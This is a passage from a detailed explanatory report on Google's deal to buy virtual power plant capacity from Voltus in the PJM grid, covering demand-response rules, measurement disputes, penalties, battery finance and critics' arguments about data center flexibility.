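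Whether $75,564 is worthwhile depends on how often PJM tells the factory to cut its power use. Davis and Scuilli, who sell demand response for Voltus, wrote that PJM dispatched customers in some zones for 30 hours in June and July 2025. At 30 hours a year, the factory would earn about $2,500 for each megawatt-hour it gives up. That is many times the usual price of electricity, but a manufacturer could still lose money if shutting down the furnace stops an expensive production line.

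The household's $76 is a reasonable return for adjusting a thermostat a few times a year. If the thermostat controls only an air conditioner, its capacity counts for six months, and the payment drops to about $38. A battery that supplies 2 kilowatts would earn only around $151 but cost several thousand dollars or more. Unless Google pays much more than the auction price, its virtual power plant will therefore probably rely on batteries that also save their owners money in other ways or provide backup power.

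The 30 percent share is an assumption, and households may get less because enrolling a thousand of them costs more than signing one factory. Competition among aggregators is also limited. The four largest held 87 percent of committed emergency demand response in 2025/26, according to Monitoring Analytics.

### Calls and metering

PJM's operators need to know how much demand will fall if they call for a reduction. Each month, aggregators report the cut they expect from their customers, by zone and notice period. They update this estimate daily from June through September, and hourly during the day once PJM has issued an emergency alert. The estimate excludes reductions that have already happened, for example because a factory is closed for repairs, so it can be much lower than the capacity the aggregator has sold.

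PJM calls for a reduction by sending an electronic message to the aggregator, which notifies the Pennsylvania factory. The factory then has two hours to reduce its load to its firm service level. If one customer cannot respond, the aggregator can substitute another of similar size in the same area with the same notice period, but it must tell PJM by the end of that day.

The aggregator submits meter data for the whole day of the call. For events that can lead to the highest penalties, the deadline is 45 days from the end of the month. PJM can accept a statistical sample for households whose meters do not record hourly use. If each of 10,000 thermostats saves about a kilowatt, a sample can estimate the total fairly well without a reading from every house.

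PJM credits the capacity payment daily and bills it weekly, whether or not it calls for a reduction in power use. Depending on the registration, the aggregator can also claim an energy payment for the power the factory did not use during a call. The aggregator can set a minimum price of up to $1,849 per megawatt-hour for this energy, a practice the market monitor wants to end.

### The dispute over how to measure a reduction

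For a customer with a firm service level, PJM measures the reduction during a summer call as:

Credited reduction = peak load contribution − (metered use × loss factor)

In winter, the formula uses the weather-adjusted winter peak load instead of the peak load contribution. It does not include what the site was using just before the call.

The market monitor wants PJM to compare the site's use with a customer baseline, which estimates what the site would have used without the call. Economic demand response already works this way, with the reduction equal to the baseline minus metered use, as in training slides by PJM (2014). In simplified form, Monitoring Analytics' *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ* (2026) compares these scores:

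PJM's score = (peak load contribution − metered use) ÷ (peak load contribution − firm service level)

Monitor's score = (baseline − metered use) ÷ (baseline − firm service level)

The results can differ widely for the Pennsylvania factory, with its peak load contribution of 3 megawatts and firm service level of 2 megawatts.

| Baseline use | Use during the call | Actual cut | PJM's credit and score | Monitor's score |
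|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 MW | 2.0 MW | 0.6 MW | 1.0 MW, 100% | 100% |
| 2.6 MW | 2.3 MW | 0.3 MW | 0.7 MW, 70% | 50% |
| 2.6 MW | 2.6 MW | none | 0.4 MW, 40% | 0% |
| 3.5 MW | 3.0 MW | 0.5 MW | none, 0% | 33% |
| 1.0 MW (factory closed) | 1.0 MW | none | 2.0 MW, 200% | 0% |

PJM's reference makes some sense for planning because the factory pays for 3 megawatts of capacity, so if it uses only 2 megawatts during a shortage, 1 megawatt is left for others. But an operator who needs demand to fall in the next two hours gets a reduction of at most 0.6 megawatts if the factory was using 2.6, and none if it was closed. PJM's method can also give a site too little credit on a very hot day, when its use starts above the peak load contribution.

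The larger problem is that when PJM adds up reductions across many sites, it counts a site that uses more than its peak load contribution as zero instead of subtracting the excess. In an example from Monitoring Analytics, two sites each have a peak load contribution of 15 megawatts and promise to cut to zero. During the call, one uses 10 megawatts and the other 25. Together they use 5 megawatts more than their combined peak load contribution, but PJM credits them with a 5-megawatt reduction, or 17 percent of the 30 megawatts they promised. Monitoring Analytics subtracts the excess and gets minus 17 percent.

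PJM also lets an aggregator offset customers that fall short of their target with others that exceed it, including a closed factory that took no action. For a call in January 2026, PJM's method gave a score of about 100 percent and the monitor's about 50 percent. The monitor's method is a better measure of what a call achieves, but it depends on a good estimate of what customers would otherwise have used.

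### Tests and penalties

If PJM does not call a site and assess its performance during the delivery year, the site must take a two-hour test. PJM schedules the tests on working days between 11 a.m. and 6 p.m., in summer one year and winter the next. It announces the date by 10 a.m. the day before and gives the usual notice before the start. A factory could therefore pass without showing that it can respond to an unexpected call at night. Sites that fail can retake the test under certain conditions.

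The charge for missing capacity is the auction revenue for that capacity plus a surcharge of 20 percent at current prices. If the factory fails completely in 2028/29 and the aggregator has no surplus elsewhere in the zone to offset it, the aggregator owes $129,538. That is $21,590 more than the factory's megawatt earns in the year.

The same daily rate applies if an aggregator sells capacity and then fails to register enough customers. But if the shortage arises because PJM lowered the rating after the auction, the aggregator pays back the auction price without the surcharge. This rule, which starts in 2026/27, limits the risk from rating changes on capacity sold in the auction, but does not determine what Voltus would owe Google.

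PJM charges its highest penalties during severe emergencies, such as when it has to reduce voltage or cut off customers. The hourly rate is one-thirtieth of a year's "net cost of new entry", PJM's estimate of the capacity revenue a new power plant needs. If that estimate were $300 per megawatt-day, the penalty would be $3,650 for each megawatt-hour not delivered. Total charges for the year cannot exceed one and a half times the auction revenue.

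Since July 2023, customers have been able to ignore an ordinary call on demand response without triggering these penalties, although they might still have to take a test. Under a change that FERC approved in June 2026, PJM will begin charging for shortfalls in ordinary calls in June 2028, at half the emergency rate. Most of the penalty money will normally go to aggregators whose customers exceed their targets, and load-serving entities will receive any remainder.

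Monitoring Analytics objects that a customer could ignore every call, pay the penalties and still make a profit. In the example above, the penalty, at half the rate, is $1,825 per megawatt-hour. If the factory received no credit during 30 hours of calls, it would owe $54,750, about half of the $107,949 that its capacity earns. The penalties would use up its revenue only after about 59 missed hours. Once PJM has assessed the factory in a call, the factory also no longer has to take the test, and failing that completely would cost more than twice as much. PJM can impose separate charges for refusing to comply in an emergency, but the ordinary penalty looks too weak to guarantee a response.

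The monitor would instead cut capacity payments in proportion to the shortfall until the customer performs in a call or test. It would also end the bonuses and return the penalty money to the customers who pay for capacity.

### Home batteries that export power

Suppose a house is using 3 kilowatts when PJM calls for a reduction, and its battery can supply 5. The battery can cover the house's use and send the other 2 kilowatts to the neighbors. Under the load management rules, PJM gives no credit for the exported 2 kilowatts, because a customer cannot reduce its metered use below zero.

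FERC's Order 2222, issued in 2020, requires grid operators to let aggregators of distributed energy resources compete in wholesale markets, including by selling power those resources export to the grid. The batteries do not have to go through PJM's interconnection queue, but the local utility must approve their exports.

The requirements are much stricter than for load management. The aggregator must send PJM data in real time, offer the resource in the energy market, and submit figures for each location one business day after a dispatch. Each registration needs at least 0.1 megawatts, the equivalent of 50 houses exporting 2 kilowatts each, and PJM limits how far apart the houses can be on the grid. Homes with net metering, which credits their bills for exported power, cannot take part in the capacity market this way. This could exclude many houses with both solar panels and a battery.

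Exports also earn less. PJM rates exported power by the type of equipment, so a kilowatt exported from a four-hour battery would be rated at 59 percent and earn about $70 in 2028/29, before the aggregator's share. The same kilowatt would earn about $108 if it reduced the house's own use, because the demand response rating would apply. But the battery would have to last for the whole call, so an aggregator may have to nominate less than the battery's full power.

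These differences may help explain why nobody offered distributed energy resources in the July 2026 auction. Unless the rules change, Voltus has good reason to use home batteries mainly to cover their owners' demand, which would leave part of the batteries' power unused on the days when PJM needs it most.

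## The case Google and Voltus make for the deal

Google could have sought a gigawatt from a new power plant or from its own data centers. Its global head of data center energy told Utility Dive in June that the company has worked to make its data centers flexible, but that paying other customers to shift their electricity use is often faster and more cost-effective. Voltus says a long contract can also pay for batteries. Both companies emphasize that the money goes to homes and businesses in the region.

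### Speed

Much of the equipment for a virtual power plant already exists. Households have thermostats, and a factory can stop a grinding line this week if it is paid enough. Voltus has to sign up these customers, connect them to its software and register them with PJM. Canary Media calls this a fast alternative to the clogged interconnection queue, with no construction needed.

In *Voltus Just Raised $225 Million to Pay You to Shift*, Jigar Shah (2026), a former US Department of Energy official, notes that the manufacturer GE Vernova is taking orders for gas turbines to be delivered in 2031. He concludes that anyone who needs capacity in 2027 or 2028 has almost nowhere to buy it other than from virtual power plants.

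Ryan Hledik, a principal at the consultancy Brattle Group, also thinks the deal offers a new way to bring capacity online quickly. According to Energy Central's *Can VPPs offer hyperscalers speedy capacity?*, he expects others to copy it once Google and Voltus prove it works. Utilities' own similar programs could complicate matters, but Hledik points out that aggregators have grown alongside those programs since the early 2000s.

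Building in small steps also reduces the cost of a wrong forecast. A company that orders a turbine today has to pay for the whole plant even if the expected data centers never arrive, whereas an aggregator can stop enrolling customers. *The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026) lists this among the advantages of distributed resources. The advantage matters in PJM, where utilities have just cut their forecasts, although Google gives up some of it by committing through 2040.

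The speed argument is weaker for batteries, which somebody has to buy and install. It also depends on how fast Voltus can recruit. According to Hledik and colleagues, California added more than 700 megawatts of controllable home batteries in under three years, or at least 230 megawatts a year. Voltus needs 270 to 360 megawatts a year but can recruit factories and shops as well as homes, so the pace seems demanding but possible.

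Even if the capacity arrives on time, the data center still needs a substation and power lines. Google saves time only if a capacity shortage is what delays the connection.

### A grid built for its peak

In its June announcement, Voltus blamed high electricity costs largely on spending years and billions of dollars on infrastructure for short periods of peak demand. Hledik and colleagues estimate that the United States uses about 50 percent of its generating capacity on average. A Duke University analysis of 22 regional power systems put the figure at 53 percent, according to Electrek's *Tesla, Google, Carrier launch coalition to save $100B+* (2026).

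A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock can use this idle capacity on most days of the year and causes a problem only when demand is near its peak. If other customers cut their use by 100 megawatts in those hours, the utility can sell another 876,000 megawatt-hours a year with little or no new capacity. The data center then helps pay for power plants and lines that customers are already paying for.

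Shah applies the same reasoning to data centers that build their own gas plants. A plant needed for only 100 hours of congestion a year does nothing for the grid in the other 8,660. Shah would rather spend the money on batteries at nearby homes and businesses, which can help every day.

Hledik and colleagues illustrate the effect on electricity rates with a simple calculation:

Change in average rate = (cost of serving new load + cost of flexibility − revenue from new load) ÷ total sales

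In their example, new customers pay $450 million a year, and total sales are 18 million megawatt-hours. If the utility spends $500 million on conventional infrastructure and energy to serve them, it has to recover the remaining $50 million from all customers, and the average rate rises by about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it spends $30 million on flexibility and that cuts its other costs to $350 million, it has $70 million left over, and the rate falls by about 0.4 cents. Whether rates rise or fall depends on whether the flexibility replaces infrastructure and on how much the new customers pay.

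### The Brattle analysis

Google and Voltus cite a Brattle analysis, *The Untapped Grid*, which found that US consumers could save more than $100 billion over the next decade through better use of the grid. The analysis covers many measures besides virtual power plants, including managed car charging, better planning and technologies that get more out of existing power lines. It does not estimate the savings from Google's deal.

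Hledik and colleagues modeled an imaginary utility with a peak demand of 3,000 megawatts and added 1,000 megawatts of new load. Half of the new load connects to the transmission system, as a data center would, and half is smaller loads such as electric cars. In the conventional case, the utility builds new infrastructure to serve nearly all of the new load. New capacity costs 30 percent more than the utility's existing capacity, but the new customers pay rates based on average costs, so everyone's rates rise to cover the difference.

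In the flexible case, 250 megawatts of the data center load requires no new capacity, because the data centers cut their electricity use at peak demand or generate their own power. The utility also develops 500 megawatts of distributed energy resources at a net cost of $50 per kilowatt-year. Each megawatt of these resources replaces 0.9 megawatts of generation capacity, 0.25 megawatts of transmission capacity and 0.4 megawatts of local distribution capacity.

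| | No new load | Conventional | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate, cents per kWh | 14.0 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| Change in rate | – | +1.4% | −3.4% |
| Generating capacity in use | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Utility earnings, $ million a year | 317 | 435 | 390 |
| Time to connect new load | – | 5–10 years | 1–5 years |

Hledik and colleagues scaled the 3.4 percent reduction nationally, assuming that electricity sales grow by 20 to 30 percent between 2025 and 2030. This gives savings of $11 billion to $17 billion a year by 2030, or $110 billion to $170 billion over ten years. The range reflects different rates of sales growth, not uncertainty about whether the measures would work. Hledik and colleagues also tested less favorable assumptions, such as half as many distributed resources or twice the cost, and rates still fell in every case.

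The model supports the general argument better than it supports the Google deal. Part of the saving comes from data centers that cut their own use or supply their own power, which the Voltus contract does not require. The cost of $50 per kilowatt-year also looks low for PJM, where demand response earns about $108 at the latest auction price. However, the $50 covers only the utility's share, and the model allows for contributions from hyperscalers. If Google pays the full cost, the utility could pay less than $50.

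A bigger difficulty is that the model fits utilities that own their power plants, while most utilities in PJM buy capacity in the market. Hledik and colleagues expect utilities that buy capacity to benefit through lower distribution costs and a smaller share of peak demand. But they warn that capacity prices may stay high where demand grows much faster than supply, and give PJM as an example. They describe the analysis as a plausible illustration, not a forecast.

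Some historical evidence supports the argument too. Between 2019 and 2024, electricity use grew and inflation-adjusted rates fell in 24 states. Some of that growth probably used spare capacity that is no longer available. Hledik told Utility Dive that such capacity is harder to find than it was two years ago.

The table also shows why utilities might hesitate. The model utility earns $45 million a year less in the flexible case than in the conventional one, even though it keeps a tenth of the net savings from distributed resources. Utilities earn a return on what they build, and Hledik acknowledged that current regulation gives them little reason to prefer the cheaper option.

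Google has a connection to the study. Brattle prepared it for GridLab, a nonprofit, and the Utilize Coalition, an industry group whose members reviewed a draft. Google is a founding member of Utilize, according to the coalition's launch announcement, published by SPAN (2026). So are Tesla, the smart panel maker SPAN and the home energy company Renew Home. Those three companies could sell more equipment or services if utilities adopted the study's ideas. Hledik and Peters also wrote a 2023 study of virtual power plants for Google. Hledik's support is therefore not fully independent of the company, though this doesn't make the calculation wrong, and the assumptions are open to inspection.

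### Long contracts and the cost of a battery

Guernsey compares contracts like Google's to the power purchase agreements that she says "revolutionized" large solar and wind projects, Trabish reported. A wind farm costs a lot to build and little to run, so its developer usually has to borrow before it has any power to sell. Lenders are wary if repayment depends on market prices 10 or 15 years ahead. If a buyer with good credit promises a fixed price for that period, the lender can work out how large a loan the income would repay.

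Trabish's article appeared three days before the October expansion and covered the original three-year deal. The comparison fits the larger deal better, because few batteries could pay for themselves in three years.

Take a refrigerated warehouse that always draws more than 1 megawatt. It is considering a battery that can supply 1 megawatt for four hours, costs $1 million after tax credits and lasts 12 years. Assume that:

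- the battery starts earning in 2028, and PJM credits the full megawatt at the 91 percent rating;
- Voltus pays the latest auction price and keeps 30 percent, which leaves the warehouse $75,564 a year;
- the lender charges 8 percent interest and counts only income that is already certain.

The largest loan that the capacity income can repay is:

Loan = annual income × (1 − 1.08^−years) ÷ 0.08

| | One-year price | 12-year contract |
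|---|---|---|
| Certain capacity income | $75,564 | $906,768 |
| Loan it can repay | $70,000 | $569,000 |
| Share of the battery's cost | 7% | 57% |
| Other savings needed each year | $123,000 | $57,000 |

The battery does the same work in both columns. With a one-year price, the warehouse might keep earning $75,564 a year, but this isn't guaranteed. At the 2024/25 auction price, the same megawatt would earn only about $6,700 a year. With the contract, the warehouse needs to earn or save another $57,000 a year from the battery, perhaps by charging it when power is cheap or by lowering its own peak charges.

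The example depends on how long the battery must run. On July 2, customers with two hours' notice had to keep their use down for eight hours. A four-hour battery could sustain only half a megawatt for that long, which would halve the capacity income and raise the other savings needed to about $95,000 a year. At the auction price, even a contract through 2040 would not pay for this battery by itself, but it could make a battery worthwhile at a site where one is already close to paying for itself.

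Such sites are valuable to Voltus. Shah reports that a store with a battery can offer ten times as much flexibility as the same store without one, presumably because a store can dim its lights but cannot turn off its refrigerators for long.

The comparison with wind and solar has two weak points. A wind farm's owner usually has a contract directly with the buyer, while the warehouse would depend on Voltus to pass on Google's money. Unless Google guarantees the payments, the warehouse's lender has to trust that Voltus will still be in business in 2040. The calculation also assumes a fixed payment. If the payment followed the auction price instead, the warehouse would bear much of the risk.

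### Payments to local customers

Google and Voltus argue that their deal sends capacity payments to local people. When a utility buys capacity from a power plant, the money goes to the plant's owner. Stan reported that Guernsey said the October expansion turns data center growth into "direct economic benefits for businesses and homes". If the full 1,170 megawatts earned the latest auction price and customers kept 70 percent, they would receive about $97 million a year, or only about $1.45 for each person in PJM's territory. The payments would therefore matter mainly to those who enroll.

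Shah writes that a typical Voltus customer gets a quarterly check worth about 20 percent of its electricity bill, and that a few get enough to cover the whole bill. One manufacturer told Guernsey that the payments had let it keep a shift of workers it was about to lay off, and a church said the checks had kept it open.

Voltus's chief executive told these stories to a sympathetic interviewer who talks to her regularly, and they cover all of Voltus's programs. Capacity payments alone would rarely cover 20 percent of a customer's electricity bill. A factory that averages 2 megawatts and pays $100 per megawatt-hour spends about $1.75 million a year on electricity. If it can cut 1 megawatt, the $75,564 covers roughly 4 percent of that. Customers who earn much more must be unusually flexible or take part in several programs.

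Advertised payments may also be higher than what customers receive. Distill Intelligence's *Voltus and Google announce Bring Your Own Capacity agreement* summarizes Voltus's announcements and lists demand response payments of $112,000 per megawatt-year. That matches the value of a megawatt at the 2027/28 auction price before an aggregator takes its share.

How much a data center's neighbors benefit depends on where Voltus enrolls customers. A town next to a Google data center in Virginia would receive nothing if the participating homes and factories were all in Illinois. It would still have the data center's power lines and construction traffic, which residents often object to.

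## The case that data centers should cut their own use first

If homes and businesses use less power during a shortage, Google's data centers can keep running at full load. Critics think the data centers should cut their own use first.

News coverage contains little direct criticism of the deal, and most of that criticism comes from a gas-industry site, a few journalists and anonymous readers. Other commentators and researchers have made a broader case against data centers without discussing this contract. They argue that households should not give up comfort for a data center, that a virtual power plant supplies almost no energy, and that a company whose demand strains the grid should reduce that demand itself.

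### Fairness to households

LampLighter (2026), a user of the discussion site Drudge Retort, accused Google in *Google Will Pay People to Use Less Electricity* of telling people to use less power so that it can drain the grid and raise their rates. One anonymous comment doesn't measure public opinion, but more careful writers have made similar complaints about data centers in general. Global Rift's *Make the AI Boom Pay Its Own Power Bill* (2026) describes a hypothetical retiree in Virginia deciding whether to turn down the heat while a nearby data center trains an AI model all night. Both buy from the same grid, but the retiree lives on a fixed income, while the data center's owner has lobbyists and billions of dollars. Anisha Steephen, a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute and a former Treasury adviser, told the sustainability publication Trellis that without reform, households will pay for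 the buildout while technology companies and utilities benefit.

PJM's prices give this complaint some force. Between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2028/29, the capacity price rose by $296 per megawatt-day. For a Maryland household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, that adds about $324 a year to its bills if its supplier passes on the full auction price. If data centers account for nearly half of this increase, as the market monitor estimates for recent capacity charges, they cost the household about $150 a year. At the latest auction price, the household would earn about $38 by enrolling a thermostat that controls only an air conditioner.

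The household is therefore giving up comfort for about a quarter of what data centers have added to its bills. A family that struggles to pay for electricity is more likely to accept the $38 than a wealthy one, so the discomfort of a warmer house may fall mostly on people with little money.

However, a household that refused the $38 would still lose the $150, because it pays the higher capacity price whether or not Google signs a contract with Voltus. The contract gives the household an option it did not have before. The comparison is a good argument for changing how PJM divides the cost of data centers, but a weak one for stopping people from selling a reduction in their electricity use if they want to.

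The complaint also applies to only part of the virtual power plant. Nobody gets hotter when a battery supplies a house or a factory stops a grinding line, although the factory's workers may lose hours. The discomfort the deal causes depends largely on how many thermostats Voltus enrolls.

Planetizen's *To power data centers, Google seeks autonomous control* (2026) explains that Voltus, not Google, would adjust thermostats, and only in homes that had agreed to it. Its headline, which refers to thousands of homes' electricity, makes the arrangement sound more intrusive than it is. But Voltus wants commitments through 2040, and a family that agrees in 2028 may feel differently after several hot summers.

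In its June statement, Google emphasized that participants are volunteers and are paid. The company has also promised more generally that households will not pay for its growth. Google's *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* commits the company to paying for all the power its data centers use and for new infrastructure costs "directly driven by our growth".

That promise may not cover the Maryland household's $150. If a data center needs a new substation, the utility can work out the cost and bill Google. But when the data center's demand makes capacity scarce, the auction price rises for everyone, so millions of other customers pay more even if Google pays all its own bills.

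### Capacity is not energy

Marcellus Drilling News' *Google to Fund Fake 100-MW "Virtual Power Plant" in PJM* (2026) is the bluntest attack on the June deal. The site, which covers the gas industry in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia, argues that virtual power plants do not exist and just use grid electricity from other sources. It would prefer "an actual, honest-to-God power plant". Cooter is milder but also notes that the virtual power plant generates no electricity, and calls the October deal a "PR coup" for Google.

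The gas industry sells fuel to power plants, so it has an obvious interest in this argument. But the point about energy is correct. Suppose PJM calls on a one-gigawatt virtual power plant for 40 hours a year, and a one-gigawatt data center runs at 80 percent of its full load on average:

Relief from the virtual power plant = 1 GW × 40 hours = 40 GWh

Data center's annual use = 1 GW × 80% × 8,760 hours = 7,008 GWh

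The data center uses about 175 times as much energy as the 40 gigawatt-hours a year that the other customers give up. Not all of that energy is saved, because air conditioners use more power after a call and batteries have to recharge. If batteries supplied the whole amount and lost 15 percent of the energy they stored, they would draw 47 gigawatt-hours from the grid, and the virtual power plant would increase total energy use by 7 gigawatt-hours a year.

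Power plants have to supply the data center's 7,008 gigawatt-hours a year, so the Voltus contract cannot replace a purchase like Google's October contract for 890 megawatts of nuclear power. The nuclear contract is about the right size, since a plant running at 90 percent of that output would produce 7,017 gigawatt-hours a year.

A virtual power plant can still replace a power plant that the grid needs for only a few hours. Suppose a region has 10 gigawatts of reliable power plants. Demand reaches 10 gigawatts on the hottest afternoon but exceeds 9 gigawatts in only 40 hours a year. A new data center that always draws one gigawatt creates a shortage in those 40 hours. In the other 8,720 hours, the existing plants can supply the data center by running more. To prevent the shortage, the region could build another gigawatt of power plants and leave them idle for most of the year, or it could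 pay customers to use a gigawatt less during those 40 hours.

The Marcellus complaint becomes stronger as more data centers arrive. Demand on a real grid exceeds lower levels for many more hours than higher ones. In a hypothetical example, demand in the same region exceeds 8 gigawatts in 300 hours and 7 gigawatts in 1,000 hours.

| New one-gigawatt data centers | Hours of shortage a year | Largest shortage |
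|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 GW |
| 2 | 300 | 2 GW |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 GW |

A factory might stop a grinding line for 40 hours a year if it is paid enough, but not for 1,000 hours, and a four-hour battery cannot cover a shortage that lasts all day. Once the third data center is added, the region needs power plants that run regularly.

PJM's forecast growth in large loads, nearly a fifth of its current peak, is comparable to the second row of the table. Virtual power plants could cover the worst hours of that growth but not all of it. Google's 1,170 megawatts are a small part of the total, so its purchase can still be useful. But the energy calculation is evidence against the idea that every data center company could do the same and leave others to build power plants.

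### What data centers have shown they can do

Critics making the third complaint agree that cutting demand is useful but question why Google's neighbors should do it. Climate commentator Peter Sinclair believes that well-managed data centers could make the grid more resilient, but writes in *Data Centers Could Make the Grid Work Better* (2026) that their operators are unlikely to do this without some pressure from regulators. Canary Media's *Should we get excited about California's latest virtual power plant?* criticizes a similar project for ignoring the data center "elephant". In that project, Google and the utility PG&E will enlist Silicon Valley homes with batteries and other devices.

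Tyler Norris, a researcher at Duke University, has provided much of the evidence for flexible data centers. In February 2025, he and his colleagues estimated that existing US grids could supply nearly 100 gigawatts of new data centers if those centers cut their annual electricity use by an average of 0.5 percent. St. John explains in *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid* that this means cutting less than half of their power for about two hours at a time, over roughly 100 hours a year.

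The two descriptions are consistent. For a 100-megawatt data center running at full load:

Energy given up = 0.5% × 100 MW × 8,760 hours = 4,380 MWh

Average cut = 4,380 MWh ÷ 100 hours = 43.8 MW

The data center would drop to about 56 megawatts during those hours and run normally for the other 99 percent of the year. The case for virtual power plants rests on the same idea, but Norris's data centers would use the grid's spare capacity without anyone else cutting back.

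The estimate covers the whole country, and spare capacity on a grid does not guarantee that a particular site has the power lines it needs. Two hours is also short compared with PJM's eight-hour call on July 2, 2026. Pausing part of a training run from 1:30 to 9:30 p.m. is a larger sacrifice than pausing it through the worst of the afternoon peak.

St. John reports that in 2024 the US Department of Energy found only one American company, Google, adjusting its data centers to the needs of the grid. Google had developed software to move less urgent work, such as processing YouTube videos, to times or places with cleaner power. According to Google Cloud, engineers extended that software so that a data center can temporarily reduce its demand when a utility or grid operator asks.

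ITPro's *Google says it will pause AI data centers to help overloaded grids* reports that Google reduced its data centers' electricity demand to help the Omaha Public Power District in January 2024, when a winter storm knocked power plants offline in Nebraska. After a demonstration with the same utility, Google extended these reductions to machine learning, the computing behind its AI models. In August 2025, it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that cover machine learning work.

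By March 2026, Google had put 1 gigawatt of its own demand response into long-term utility contracts. Michael Terrell, its head of advanced energy, announced the total and named three more utilities: Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Terrell (2026) writes in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that the agreements help new data centers connect more quickly by covering the gap until new power plants and storage are ready. Google is evidently willing to slow its computing if that gets it connected sooner.

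This gigawatt is about the same size as the Voltus purchase, so Google appears to ask as much of itself as of others, but most of Google's own flexibility is on the wrong grids to answer critics in PJM. Of the five utilities, only Indiana Michigan Power is in PJM, and a data center that cuts its use in Arkansas or Minnesota does little for a household in Maryland on a hot afternoon.

The DTE agreement suggests how much one data center might cut its own use. It includes 350 megawatts of demand response for a proposed one-gigawatt campus in Michigan, Latitude Media reported. If all of that comes from the campus, Google expects to be able to cut its load there by about 35%. Replacing the one-gigawatt Voltus contract would then take about 2,900 megawatts of equally flexible data centers in PJM.

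Contracts are also weaker evidence than results. The Omaha reduction was a response to a real emergency, but it came before Google's 2025 agreements on AI computing. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit funded largely by utilities, is testing flexible computing through its DCFlex initiative, whose sites include an Oracle data center in Arizona and a Google one in North Carolina. In September 2026, Google and Nvidia launched an alliance with the software company Emerald AI to make data centers more flexible, Stan reported. OpenAI is testing a program in Georgia to reduce its data centers' demand at peak hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*.

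These projects suggest that the industry takes the idea seriously. Grid operators will want to know whether a large AI data center can hold a deep cut in power use for eight hours, several days in a row, and signing a contract or joining an alliance does not show that it can.

How much a data center can cut its power use depends largely on what its computers are doing. E&E News' *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid* explains that companies may be able to move the training of AI models to another time or place. A training run can finish a day later, for example. Astrid Atkinson, who used to lead Google's work on keeping its computing reliable and now runs the grid-software company Camus Energy, also considers training more flexible than time-sensitive work such as processing financial transactions.

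Terrell has acknowledged these limits. "Some of our loads can't be curtailed," he told St. John in 2025. When he announced the gigawatt of contracts, he said this flexibility will be available only at certain locations.

### The cost of idle chips

Google's main reason for paying other people rather than cutting its own use is financial. Amanda Peterson Corio, its global head of data center energy, told Utility Dive that a data center's chips can represent "billions and billions of dollars of hardware" that is useful to customers only while running. She accepted that some AI training might be flexible but said Google wanted to draw on every resource in the system.

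To test this with a rough calculation, suppose a data center costs $40 million per megawatt, most of it for chips, and lasts five years. That is $8 million per megawatt each year, or about $913 for every megawatt-hour the data center could use. The table compares the cost of leaving one megawatt of equipment idle with the cost of keeping it running by either paying other customers to use less power or installing a battery. Paying other customers costs $107,949 a year, the value of one megawatt of demand response at the latest auction price. The battery costs $2 million, repaid over 12 years at 8 percent interest. That is twice the price assumed earlier for a four-hour battery, because this one has to run for eight hours.

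| Way to cover one megawatt | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Leave equipment idle for 40 hours | $36,500 |
| Leave equipment idle for 100 hours | $91,300 |
| Leave equipment idle for 200 hours | $182,600 |
| Pay other customers at the auction price | $107,900 |
| Install an eight-hour battery at the data center | $265,400 |

On these assumptions, idling the equipment is the cheapest choice if PJM calls for cuts for less than about 118 hours a year. In some zones, PJM called for 30 hours of cuts in June and July 2025. The cost of the chips alone therefore does not support Corio's argument, because a few dozen hours is a very small part of the year.

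Google has already paid for the chips, so by pausing them it loses the value of the work they would have done, not the cost of the hardware. At 40 hours a year, paying other customers to cut their use becomes cheaper if that work is worth more than about $2,700 per megawatt-hour, or three times the cost of the equipment. A company with more demand for AI than it can serve might well value its computing that highly. A training run that Google could postpone overnight, or move to a data center with spare chips in another region, is less likely to be worth that much.

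The number of hours of cuts is also uncertain and could rise once PJM's round-the-clock rules start in June 2027. A company that promises to cut its own computing bears that risk for as long as the promise lasts. Under the Voltus contract, the enrolled customers bear it, and Google may be paying partly to avoid an open-ended obligation.

Corio's argument is most convincing for services that people are using at the time, because an interruption could drive customers away from Google. The critics have the better case on training, at least while calls remain rare. Google could also pause a third of the load at its more flexible data centers in PJM while still paying for the Voltus capacity, which would help the grid more than either measure alone.

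Data centers can also keep their chips running without drawing power from the grid. Most have backup generators, and the Department of Energy estimates that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation sits unused across the country (Gil, 2026, *Energy Department Wants Data Centers to Stop Draining the Grid*). Just before the July 2026 heat wave, the department allowed PJM to order large customers to switch to their own backup power as a last resort before blackouts.

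This avoids idle chips but creates pollution. Many backup generators burn diesel, and Norris warned in 2025 against running them for 200 hours a year to get data centers connected faster. Google would also find it awkward to run diesel generators at its own sites after barring its virtual power plant's customers from using fossil-fueled ones. Batteries are cleaner, but going by the table, they would cost about two and a half times as much as paying other customers, unless they saved the data center money in other ways.

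Cutting power use at the data center relieves the lines and substations that serve the site, which enrolling customers hundreds of miles away cannot do.

Ellen Zuckerman, who leads Google's energy market development in the Americas, called virtual power plants a key short-term solution, according to IT之家's *为给数据中心腾出电网容量，谷歌付费让家庭、企业减少用电* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. The article also reports that Google is studying how to reduce its data centers' power use at peak times. But the Voltus contract runs through 2040, which is long for a short-term solution, and it could reduce the pressure on Google to make its own computing more flexible.

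Google's $2 billion data center in Fort Wayne, Indiana, is the clearest example of what the company will give up in PJM. Under an agreement with Indiana Michigan Power, Google will limit the site's power use during critical hours and give the utility credit for some of the carbon-free energy Google has bought in the region. The public version of the plan omits many details for confidentiality, and St. John reported that this had raised concerns among consumer advocates.

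## The case that new data centers must bring new supply

Some people who want data centers to bear more of a shortage would make their owners choose between bringing enough new capacity to match a data center's demand and having it lose power first. PJM tried to write that choice into its rules in August 2026. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, 13 days before Google and Voltus announced their larger deal. Google is therefore voluntarily doing something close to what PJM wanted to require.

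### Why PJM and its allies want a rule

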